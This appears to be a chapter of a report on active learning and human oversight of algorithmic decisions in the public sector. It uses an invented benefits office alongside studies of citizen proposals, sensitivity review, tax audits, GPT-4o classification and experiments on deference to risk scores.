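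With three or more labels, the measures can select different claims. For example, the office's model might distinguish "no error", "income error" and "rent error", and give one claim probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin selects the first claim because its top two labels are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy both select the second. Settles found that comparisons of the measures had mixed results and that the best choice may depend on the task.

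Query by committee uses disagreement among several models instead of one model's uncertainty. Developers train the models on the same labels, have each predict a label for every unlabelled case, and select the cases on which the predictions differ most. They can measure the disagreement by applying the entropy formula to the shares of the vote. If five models split three to two over a claim, the result is 0.97, and if they agree it is 0. According to Settles, committees of only two or three models have worked well. A committee might disagree about the restaurant worker if one model gives less weight to the income mismatch. But if the old labels consistently mark irregular income as an error, all five models may learn the same mistake and agree about her.

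### Deciding when to stop

Settles writes that, in principle, labelling should stop when new labels would cost more than the current model's errors. A benefits office would have to put a price on wrongly cutting someone's rent support before it could apply that test.

Developers have therefore devised stopping rules that need only the model and its data. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, sort them into three families. Some rules stop when the model's estimated performance reaches a target, some when the remaining cases would barely change the model, and some when the model's confidence is high enough. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Active Learning Stopping Strategies for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, tried five rules on British government records and found that all of them tended to stop too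 early. One of the five stops when the model's average confidence about the unlabelled documents has not risen for three rounds, and another stops when its predictions have been almost the same for three rounds.

Rules based on confidence can fail because, as Kottke and colleagues point out, uncertainty sampling can leave whole regions of the data unexplored, so that a model performs poorly while appearing very confident. Suppose the benefits office's model learns in an early round that irregular income means error. It then scores most restaurant workers near 0.9, the software selects none of their claims for labelling, and the high average confidence makes the work look finished.

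Many projects have no formal rule for when to stop labelling. Schröder and colleagues compared nine software libraries for active learning in early 2023, and six offered no stopping rule. In Settles's experience, money or some other outside limit usually ends the labelling before an automatic rule would. An auditor could reasonably ask who decided to stop and what error rate they were prepared to accept.

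### What the design could add to accountability

Active learning could help an agency answer for its model because it directs limited staff time to doubtful cases, where a person is more likely to find something wrong. Each check also produces a label. If the agency records who gave the label, when, what the model's score was and whether the labeller had seen it, an auditor could later find that one team marked nearly every irregular income as an error. Without such a log, nobody may be able to explain why the model treats waiters with irregular incomes as it does.

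*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes openness to the public from openness to auditors, and argues that both can provide accountability. A log of labels is better suited to auditors because it consists of people's private claims, but the office could still publish its labelling instructions and totals. Even a complete log shows only what staff answered, not whether they read the file, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act on what an auditor finds.

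Repeated retraining also makes decisions harder to account for. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) warns that adaptive systems create uncertainty about future behaviour, a particular problem for bodies that must account for their decisions. If the benefits office retrains monthly, the same claim might score 0.9 in March and 0.6 in April. To explain the March decision to a tribunal, the office would need to have kept the March model.

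The technical literature mostly makes a more modest claim. Settles, and Schröder and colleagues, present active learning as a way to get an accurate model from fewer labels. Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, come closer to a claim about accountability. Their Microsoft laboratory builds models with charities, governments and other partner organisations, and they report that active learning lets the partners' staff take part directly in the modelling, because the staff's labels feed into the final product. The data-labelling provider Humans in the Loop explicitly promises "greater transparency" in its blog post *How Do You Build Human-in-the-Loop AI Pipelines Using Active Learning*, on the grounds that interaction with a model makes its uncertainties and weaknesses clearer.

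These arguments are about what the people building or using a model can learn from it. They may well be right, and an office that understands its model's weak points is better able to explain them. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the office and impose consequences, and labelling does not provide one. The case for active learning as an accountability measure is mainly inferred from how the method works.

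### Why selected cases mislead about overall error

Because active learning selects cases that are useful for training, their labels are a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. In an invented example, the benefits office's model scores 10,000 claims. It is confident about 9,000 of them and wrong on 2% of those, which makes 180 errors. It is uncertain about the other 1,000 and wrong on 30% of those, which makes 300 errors. The true error rate is 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%.

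The office can check 500 claims. It could use uncertainty sampling and take them all from the uncertain group, or it could draw a random audit sample, in which every claim has the same chance of selection regardless of the model's confidence.

| | 500 uncertain claims | 500 random claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, on average | 150 | 24 |
| Of these, confident errors | 0 | 9 |
| Error rate among checked claims | 30% | 4.8% |
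| True error rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The uncertain claims yield six times as many errors, so checking them makes sense if the aim is to correct as many payments as possible. But a manager who took 30% as the overall error rate would overestimate it sixfold. A manager who corrected the 150 errors and assumed that the confident scores were correct would leave 180 other people with wrong results, including the restaurant worker.

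The random sample contains few errors but estimates the true error rate quite well. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.048 × 0.952/500), or about 0.0096. Roughly 19 samples in 20 will therefore give an estimate within 1.9 percentage points of the truth, or between about 3% and 7%. The sample is much less informative about small groups. If 40 of the confident errors concern restaurant workers, an audit of 500 would on average include two of those errors, too few to show a pattern.

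Kottke and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with simulated data. When the labelled cases lay close to the boundary between two groups, the accuracy measured on them was far below the model's true accuracy. When they lay well away from the boundary, the measured accuracy tended to be too high. An agency could therefore make a model look worse than it is by checking only hard cases, or better by checking only easy ones. Kottke and colleagues also tested several ways of estimating a model's performance during active learning, and none was reliable even on this very simple problem.

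Measuring errors on the claims used for training also distorts the result. Models usually do better on their training cases than on new ones, so the measured error comes out too low, while selecting difficult cases pushes it up. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) separates the two effects and says that almost all work on active learning for neural networks at the time ignored the effect of selection. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes how the two can partly cancel out. The office would have no easy way of knowing which was larger. It can avoid both by drawing the audit sample at random and keeping those claims out of training until it has measured the error.

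An office can find more errors and still estimate the total if it checks a larger share of the uncertain claims, knows each claim's chance of selection, and weights the results accordingly. Suppose it draws 250 claims at random from each group. Each uncertain claim in the sample represents four, because there are 1,000 in the group, and each confident claim represents 36. On average, the office finds 75 errors among the uncertain claims and five among the confident ones, so it estimates 75 × 4 + 5 × 36 = 480 errors, which is the true total. Without the weights, it would report an error rate of 16% instead of 4.8%. A simple random sample of 500 claims would find 24 errors on average, rather than 80, and its estimate would be slightly less precise.

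Weighting cannot make a sample chosen by ordinary uncertainty sampling representative, because the software always picks the least certain claims and confident claims have no chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which test cases to label that avoids this problem. The method gives every remaining case some chance of selection and uses a weighting formula that allows for the probabilities changing after each label.

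Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also note that an agency would generally get a biased estimate if it treated a second AI model's predictions as true labels instead of paying people to check the outputs. Their method keeps the human labels and uses the predictions only to reduce random noise. For each checked case, it takes the true error and subtracts a multiple of the difference between that case's predicted error and the average predicted error of all cases. These differences sum to zero over the whole collection, so with a fixed multiple they do not bias the estimate, even if the second model is poor, though a poor model can make the estimate noisier. In tests on numerical data and images, the method needed fewer labels than earlier methods. It does not correct for errors in the human labels.

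### When confirmations become training labels

Many systems have no separate labelling exercise. Reviewers approve or change outputs as they work, and the agency treats those decisions as labels. This seems to save work, but the agency has to assume that approved outputs were right. In *Fault Lines* (2026), people working in the British public sector described colleagues who rely too heavily on AI outputs.

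In another invented example, the benefits office's model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers correct 40 of the errors, approve the other 60 in deference to the model, and leave all the correct outputs alone. The log now contains 40 corrections, an apparent error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 10%. If the office retrains on the log, the new model learns from the 40 corrections but also from 60 errors marked as correct.

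The corrections may still improve the model, but the office can no longer measure the improvement. If it tests new models against its log, one that corrected all 100 errors would disagree with the log 60 times and appear to be 6% wrong. The office would instead choose a worse model that corrected only the 40 errors the caseworkers caught, because that model would appear perfect.

False confirmations can also make active learning less likely to catch similar errors. Each time a reviewer approves a flag on a restaurant worker's correct claim, the training data gains another example in which irregular income appears to indicate error. Retraining on that example is likely to push the scores of similar claims further from 0.5, making uncertainty sampling less likely to select them. The problem could be worse in a human-on-the-loop design, where the office might record a cut as confirmed merely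 because nobody objected within 48 hours.

Better labels take more staff time, which agencies hope to save. Settles describes systems that fill in a suggested label to reduce the work, and Kshirsagar and colleagues mention pre-filling the most common answer to save keystrokes. Both practices could anchor staff to the suggested answer. The office could instead have staff label its random audit sample without seeing the model's output, and use the result to check the log. In the illustration, an accurate blind check would give an estimate near 10%, and its gap from the logged 4% would show roughly how many errors the caseworkers were approving.

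Labellers make mistakes even without a suggested label. Settles observes that some cases are hard for people as well as for models, and that people get tired. Uncertainty sampling may make this worse by giving them many difficult cases. Having several people label the same claim can help. Settles also reports a study of language documentation with one expert and one novice. The expert worked more efficiently on uncertain passages and gained little from suggested labels, while the novice did better with random passages and benefited from the suggestions. Two people are too few to generalise from, but a method that suits an experienced caseworker may not suit a new recruit.

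### Who defines the labels

Many public decisions have no right answer until someone defines the terms, although we have so far assumed that every case has one. In the benefits office, "error" could mean that two income records disagree, that the payment was wrong, or that the claimant failed to report something. The restaurant worker's claim is an error under only the first definition. If the instructions use that definition, a careful labeller will mark her claim as an error, and neither random audits nor blind labelling will reveal a problem.

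Kshirsagar and colleagues warn that people interpret labels differently in socially important fields. "Depression", for example, has a looser meaning in conversation than in a clinic. They recommend clear categories, several labellers for each case, and a check on how often they agree. High agreement shows that staff apply a definition consistently, but not that the definition is fair, because two caseworkers who both follow a bad instruction will agree.

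McDonald and colleagues used government records in which "sensitive" meant that a document contained certain information exempt from release under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Parliament supplied the legal definition, and experienced government reviewers applied it. Their judgement often depends on context. In McDonald and colleagues' example, a sentence about money missing from a company's accounts may be harmless until another document reveals that the company's chief executive is a politician abroad. Reviewers therefore like to read related documents together, but active learning orders documents to help train the model, so the researchers wanted to know when the process could safely stop. A member of the public who wanted one of these documents would have no part in labelling it, and could hardly argue that the label was wrong without seeing the document.

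Active learning gives influence over the model to whoever answers the questions. In the projects that Kshirsagar and colleagues describe, those people belong to the partner organisation, which also decides what counts as a good result. Here the benefits office has that role, and claimants have no say in how their cases are labelled. The restaurant worker's score is based on labels given to thousands of other people's files, and she has no obvious way to challenge those labels. Before labelling begins, the office could show claimants' organisations the instructions and some anonymised examples, and give them a way to object. They could then point out that a mismatch between two income records is normal for anyone who works irregular hours.

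## Tests of active learning on public records, citizens' submissions and tax audits

Researchers usually test active learning by simulation. They take a collection that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the software selects that item. This lets them compare several selection rules on the same cases with little effort, but it doesn't capture staff fatigue, office targets or the effects on people whose cases depend on the answer. Researchers have simulated three public-sector tasks in some detail: sorting residents' suggestions, finding exempt material in government records, and choosing tax returns to audit.

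### Sorting residents' suggestions

In autumn 2017, the authorities in Bonn, Moers and the Cologne district of Ehrenfeld asked residents how to improve cycling. Residents marked places on an online map and wrote what they wanted changed. Planners then needed the proposals sorted into eight categories, including traffic lights, signage and lighting. Public bodies often match such categories to departments, so a complaint about a dark underpass may reach staff who can't fix the lighting if someone files it under "cycle path quality".

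Romberg (2023), in *Machine-assisted Text Classification of Public Participation Contributions*, reprints a 2022 study in which she and Tobias Escher tested whether active learning could reduce this work. They used BERT, an early language model that needs labelled examples before it can sort texts. The model started with 20 random proposals and received 20 more labels in each round. For comparison, they trained the same model on 80% of the proposals and counted how many labels active learning needed to come close to its accuracy.

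| | Bonn | Ehrenfeld | Moers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 2,314 | 366 | 459 |
| Accuracy with 80% labelled | 76% | 75% | 80% |
| Labels needed to come close | 500 | 180 | 120 |
| Share of all proposals | 22% | 49% | 26% |

The selection rules contributed less than the table suggests. Romberg and Escher also trained BERT on proposals chosen at random, and it did well on those too. The other rules beat random choice mainly when a proposal could belong to several categories. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from BERT itself, which had learned a good deal of German before it was trained on the proposals.

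The researchers also estimated the staff time saved, assuming 30 seconds per label. Labelling every Bonn proposal by hand would take just over 19 hours. Active learning would take ten hours, with about four spent labelling 500 proposals, one waiting for the software, and nearly five correcting some 580 wrong categories. In Ehrenfeld, they estimated a saving of 20%, or less than 40 minutes of a three-hour job.

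The estimate includes time to correct errors but not to find them. Romberg and Escher expect staff to notice errors when they process the proposals later, which is plausible if a planner reads every one anyway. If staff had to check all 1,814 machine-sorted proposals in Bonn separately, at 30 seconds each, the work would take another 15 hours and eliminate the saving.

Overall accuracy also hides weak results on rare topics. In Ehrenfeld only one proposal was mainly about lighting, so the researchers couldn't evaluate that category. Even after training on 80% of the data, BERT had an F1 score of 0.36 on Ehrenfeld's 16 signage proposals, compared with 0.83 on the 195 about managing cycle traffic. It scored 0.73 on nine Moers proposals about bicycle parking, but that figure varied widely between test runs. In general, the software is more likely to misfile a concern that few other residents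 raised.

Practitioners who worked with Romberg worried that software might miss some topics altogether, which could be reason enough for them not to use it. In a follow-up study, she tried five selection rules on six text collections and counted how many rounds of 50 labels each rule needed to find at least one example of every topic. On the Bonn proposals, now divided into 29 topics, random selection took about eight rounds on average and the best rule took five.

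The results were less reassuring on a collection of questions with 46 categories. Margin sampling, which picks cases whose top two labels are nearly tied, was consistently among the best rules for accuracy. But it needed 28 rounds on average to find every category, and in the worst case a person would have had to label over three-quarters of the collection. Romberg had also removed all topics with fewer than five examples before the test, so a concern that only one or two residents raised could not count as missed.

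### Finding exempt material in government records

Before a government releases records to the public, someone must check them for exempt material, such as personal details or remarks that could damage relations with another country. British officials call this sensitivity review. There are now too many emails and other digital documents for people to review unaided.

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in *Active Learning Strategies for Technology Assisted Sensitivity Review*, simulated the process with 3,801 government documents. Government reviewers had found exempt material in 502 of them. In each round, the reviewer labels 20 documents and highlights any sensitive passages. The software then retrains its classifier, giving extra weight to the highlighted words. The most successful version gave extra weight only to highlighted words that also helped to separate sensitive documents from the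 rest.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sensitive documents and the share of other documents that the classifier identifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5. With margin sampling and highlights, the classifier reached about 0.7 after 820 documents. Without highlights it needed 1,700, just over twice as many. Both versions used active learning, and the experiment did not include random selection, so it can't show how much active learning by itself reduced the number of documents needed.

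After 250 documents, balanced accuracy was 0.59 with margin sampling and still 0.5 with entropy sampling. When there are only two labels, the two rules should rank documents in the same order, so the gap probably comes from how the team implemented them.

Officials still read every document before release, because a mistake could expose an informant and put the informant's family at risk. Training the classifier on half as many documents therefore does not halve the review. The classifier can only help officials work faster or more accurately.

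In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested how predictions of which documents are sensitive affect the people reviewing them. They recruited eight people who had studied or worked in politics or international relations and knew the Freedom of Information Act. Each participant judged three batches of 20 documents, and a government expert had judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive. One batch had no predictions, one had predictions that always matched the expert's judgments, and one had simulated predictions that were right about three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the other 15, a balanced accuracy of 0.7.

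| Average per batch | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sensitive documents missed, out of 5 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Other documents wrongly marked sensitive, out of 15 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Words reviewed per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

These reviewers did no better than chance without predictions, so the predictions helped them a great deal. But they were only as accurate as the classifier alone when its predictions were imperfect, and less accurate than it when its predictions were perfect, because they overruled correct answers. This was reasonable, since the researchers had warned them that the classifier could be wrong and had not told them how accurate it was. The reviewers saw each prediction before they read the document, so some anchoring is likely. With only eight participants,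 the exact figures are uncertain.

Perfect predictions prevented more wrongful releases than imperfect ones did, but they did not reduce wrongful withholding. McDonald and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to better judgements on documents that were not sensitive, but the individual reviewers' results suggest it came mainly from better judgements on sensitive documents.

### What a wrongly withheld document costs

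Better sensitivity review most clearly benefits people whom a careless release would expose, and the department that would have to answer for it. A requester gains if faster review brings documents out sooner. But one of the field's two usual measures gives little weight to the error that harms her. It is called F2, and with a little algebra it can be written as:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

Here TP is the number of sensitive documents found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of releasable documents wrongly marked sensitive. Missing a sensitive document counts four times as much as wrongly marking a releasable one sensitive, and correctly releasing a document adds nothing to the score. McDonald and colleagues chose this measure because releasing a sensitive document can have severe consequences.

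A department that withheld all 3,801 documents in the earlier simulation would have an F2 of 2,510 / (2,510 + 3,299), or 0.43. The best method McDonald and colleagues tested there averaged 0.45 over the whole simulated review, so a department that looked only at F2 could hardly tell that the classifier had learned something useful. The improvement is clearer in balanced accuracy, which averaged 0.65 for the same method, compared with 0.5 for withholding everything.

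Wrongful withholding is also hard to discover. Someone will probably notice if a department releases an informant's name, but a requester who is denied a harmless memo sees only the refusal, and the wrong label may stay in the training data. A department could look for such errors with a blind check of a random sample of withheld documents.

Using historical decisions as labels carries the same risk. McDonald and colleagues describe work by Souza and colleagues (2016), who trained models to predict the original security marking of US State Department cables. The models did best at separating unclassified cables from confidential and secret ones, with an F1 of 0.92. That score measures agreement with the officials who marked the cables, so if those officials classified too many, a model with a perfect score would too.

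### Choosing tax returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns that look wrong so that it can collect unpaid tax. It also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly.

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. In each simulated year, the software chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results after a delay. They repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

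Their method, adaptive bin sampling, combines prediction with chance. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find, and the software groups returns with similar predictions. It then draws groups at random, favouring those with high predictions, and picks returns at random within them. Because the software knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results accordingly:

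Estimated average = Σ(w × r / p) / Σw

The upper sum covers the audited returns and the lower sum covers all available returns. For each return, r is the extra tax found, p is its chance of selection, and w is a weight that makes the collection representative of all taxpayers.

| How the software chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding under $200 |
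|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted amount, plus 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted amount found the most tax, but the estimate for the whole population was wrong by 16% on average. For the total tax gap, which the IRS had put at $441 billion, that would be an error of about $72 billion. Adaptive bin sampling found almost as much tax with nearly no bias, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from a random sample, so the figure for any one year could easily be wrong by 30%. Another setting reduced the spread to 24.5% but found $1 million less tax.

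The mixture with 10% random audits has the lowest typical total error (bias and spread combined), at about 10%, compared with about 15% for random selection and 31% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. Measuring the bias requires a good random sample, which is a strong reason to keep some random audits even if they find less tax.

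The last column matters more directly to taxpayers. Of 600 people audited at random, about 319 would go through an audit that found less than $200. Adaptive bin sampling would reduce that to about 226. Getting a label takes much more work here than in the cycling study, because the IRS has to audit somebody to get one. When the software selects a return partly to learn from it, the taxpayer bears part of the burden of training the software.

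The methods that found more tax tended to select people with higher incomes for audit. A rule that favoured returns the model was uncertain about selected even more high-income people, but did not find more tax. Some of the model's uncertainty may arise because rich people's affairs are hard to audit, and more audits of the same kind would not resolve it.

Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was incorporating this and related research into how it selects audits. Their results come from past audits, and they did not study what taxpayers selected for audit were told or could challenge.

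### What language models have changed

The text classifiers in these tests needed hundreds of labels. Newer language models can sort texts using written descriptions of the categories and a few examples, and the UK government has used them to build tools for consultation responses. An agency using such a model has less need to choose texts for people to label, but it must still choose which outputs people should check.

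*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) studied that choice by having OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. GPT-4o was already about two years old, so newer models may well be more accurate. Yorke compared eight reasonable setups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy against human labels was between 68.2% and 70.3% for all eight, but 24% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup.

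Yorke then applied a simple rule that would send any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the setup, the rule flagged 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, or roughly 11 to 490 questions. With the default setup it flagged 36%, and 83.6% of the rest agreed with the human labels, so about 126 questions where the output and the human label disagreed would have gone unreviewed. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged almost nothing, and about 370 such questions would have gone unreviewed.

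The cause may be technical: the software took its score from one point in the model's output, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. The score might then have had little to do with the label. But an agency could make the same mistake and still truthfully say that people review all uncertain outputs.

Sending people the questions on which the setups disagree, as in query by committee, would not solve the problem either. It would have sent reviewers 291 questions but missed another 191, on which all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders chose a different one. The setups all used the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

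No reviewers took part in the experiment, so the results show how many cases would reach a person but not what that person would do with them. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they generally call for human oversight but let public bodies and suppliers decide how cases reach a reviewer. An auditor would therefore need to see the rule an agency uses and a sample of the cases that rule lets through.

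### Whose label counts as correct

All these tests score software by how well it agrees with an official or a trained coder. One analyst had checked every category for the cycling proposals, and one government expert had judged each document for the sensitivity study. In earlier checks that McDonald and colleagues cite, such experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.55 when two people judged each document and 0.44 when four did, on scales where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

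When the eight participants in the sensitivity study worked without predictions, their agreement with each other was 0.41, almost as high as among the experts, but they matched the expert's answers no better than chance. The tax study used auditors' adjustments as labels, and Henderson and colleagues note that audits may measure misreporting at high incomes inaccurately.

Sometimes more than one label is defensible. One question in Yorke's collection was about a financial crisis at a refuge for women facing violence from their partners. The human coders and five of the setups labelled it law and crime, while three setups chose social welfare. The choice would change a count of how often Parliament discussed domestic violence as a welfare problem.

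The tests mostly measure how many labels are saved, how fast people read or how much tax is found. An agency could improve on all of these without giving anyone outside it more power to question a decision. Researchers could start to examine that power using the German cycling consultations, where residents picked a category when they submitted a proposal, and moderators and later the analyst could change it. Researchers could compare the software's categories with the residents' own choices, and ask residents whose proposals had moved whether the new category still described what they wanted.

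## Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

The eight people who reviewed government documents for McDonald and colleagues made fewer mistakes with a classifier's predictions than without them, but they also overruled some correct ones. Eight people are too few to show how common that is. In larger experiments, mostly online, some participants get an algorithm's advice, while others get no advice or the same advice from a human expert. Researchers assign participants to these groups at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the advice.

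### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and many judges see a computed risk score first. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave the prediction part of this task to 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again if released. About 300 of the participants also saw a score from a model the researchers had built to resemble the ones courts use.

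All the defendants had in fact been released, so the researchers knew what had happened and could pay people for accuracy. They used this formula, in which the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 for none:

Reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

A prediction of 30% for a defendant who committed no violation earns 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The false positive rate in the table is the share of defendants without a violation who were wrongly predicted to commit one, using a 50% cut-off.

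| Who made the predictions | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it, and fewer than a quarter of them beat it. Their ratings of the score's accuracy had no relation to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, so they couldn't tell when to trust it. People who were more confident in their own predictions had done worse.

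Green and Chen then measured how far the score moved people's predictions about each defendant:

Influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction from people without the score, t is the average from people with it, and r is the score. If people without the score predict 30%, the score is 50% and people who see it predict 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, or about 26% higher for Black defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

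Some of this was double counting, because participants reacted to earlier convictions in the profile that the model had already taken into account. Black defendants in the data had more of these convictions on average. Once the researchers controlled for such features, race no longer predicted how participants departed from the score, but it still predicted how much a high score raised their risk estimates. A defendant who obtained her score and checked the arithmetic would not find this bias, because it arose when people used the score.

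A judge also has to weigh the risk against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a score changes that balance. They recruited 2,140 online participants for two tasks, bail and government loans for home improvements, and showed the score to half of them. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions. The rest only predicted risk, which let the researchers estimate how risky each person seemed without prompting the decision-makers to think about risk. They then modelled the chance of a refusal (jail or no loan) from three terms:

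perceived risk + score shown + (perceived risk × score shown)

If the score only improved people's predictions, the last two terms would have no effect, and people who saw the same risk in an applicant would make the same decision with or without the score. But in the loans task, participants who saw the score refused applicants more often at every level of perceived risk. In the bail task, seeing the score made participants' decisions more sensitive to increases in risk. Green and Chen used simulations to separate these changes in decision-making from the effect of better predictions. They estimated that the changes would reduce government aid by 8.3% and widen the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

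An agency that tested only the accuracy of its staff's predictions would miss this. A rejected applicant might get a correct explanation of her risk of default but never learn that the loan scheme had become more cautious without anyone deciding it should. The percentages are simulated, though, and Green and Chen knew of no government that used risk scores for such loans.

The participants in both experiments were members of the public. Green and Chen argue that judges are susceptible to many of the same biases. They describe another team's experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Judges who saw a risk assessment were more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one.

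### An algorithm's score or a consultant's score

Comparing advice with no advice can't show whether people defer to algorithms in particular. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, therefore compared an algorithm's advice with identical advice from human consultants. In their three Dutch studies, participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Ordinary citizens were suitable participants because parents and other volunteers sit on such boards in the Netherlands.

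For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants. They told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

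| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead of following the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert when other evidence contradicts both.

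The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes or prior beliefs. For about half the participants, the researchers changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw this surname dismissed the teacher, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a typical Dutch surname.

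That is roughly 47 people out of 383 against 35 out of 409, so the evidence is weak. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 4.2%. The more usual two-sided test gives 8.3%, above the customary limit of 5%. The study also shows little sign of the effect when the advice came from an algorithm. With the algorithm's score, 11.6% dismissed El Amrani and 10.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. With the consultants' score, the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that algorithms make selective adherence worse.

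The result was reversed among civil servants. 5.0% dismissed El Amrani, while 8.3% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch surname. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

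Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, at least for a while. They also consider, and can't rule out, that respondents may have wanted to appear unprejudiced because the survey panel had links to the government. There is some evidence that the scandal affected trust in algorithms, because civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the consultants' advice.

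A teacher who lost her job through selective adherence would struggle to prove it, because her score really was the lowest and any board member could cite it as the reason. The pattern shows only when someone compares many decisions about people with similar scores. In the invented benefits office, a claimant could not find it from her own file. An auditor would need a log of which flags caseworkers confirmed and which they cleared, broken down by group of claimants.

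### Fair and discriminatory advice

The EDPS used an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to argue that reviewers may not want to correct unfair advice. The full results are more complicated. In the first stage, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers used these data to train models that predicted how well an "applicant" would work or repay.

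The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in the same countries, half from personnel departments and half from banking. None took part as a public official. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

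Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which means discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

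The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got chosen. Participants without an AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. An agency therefore can't assume that a biased tool is harmless just because its staff often ignore it.

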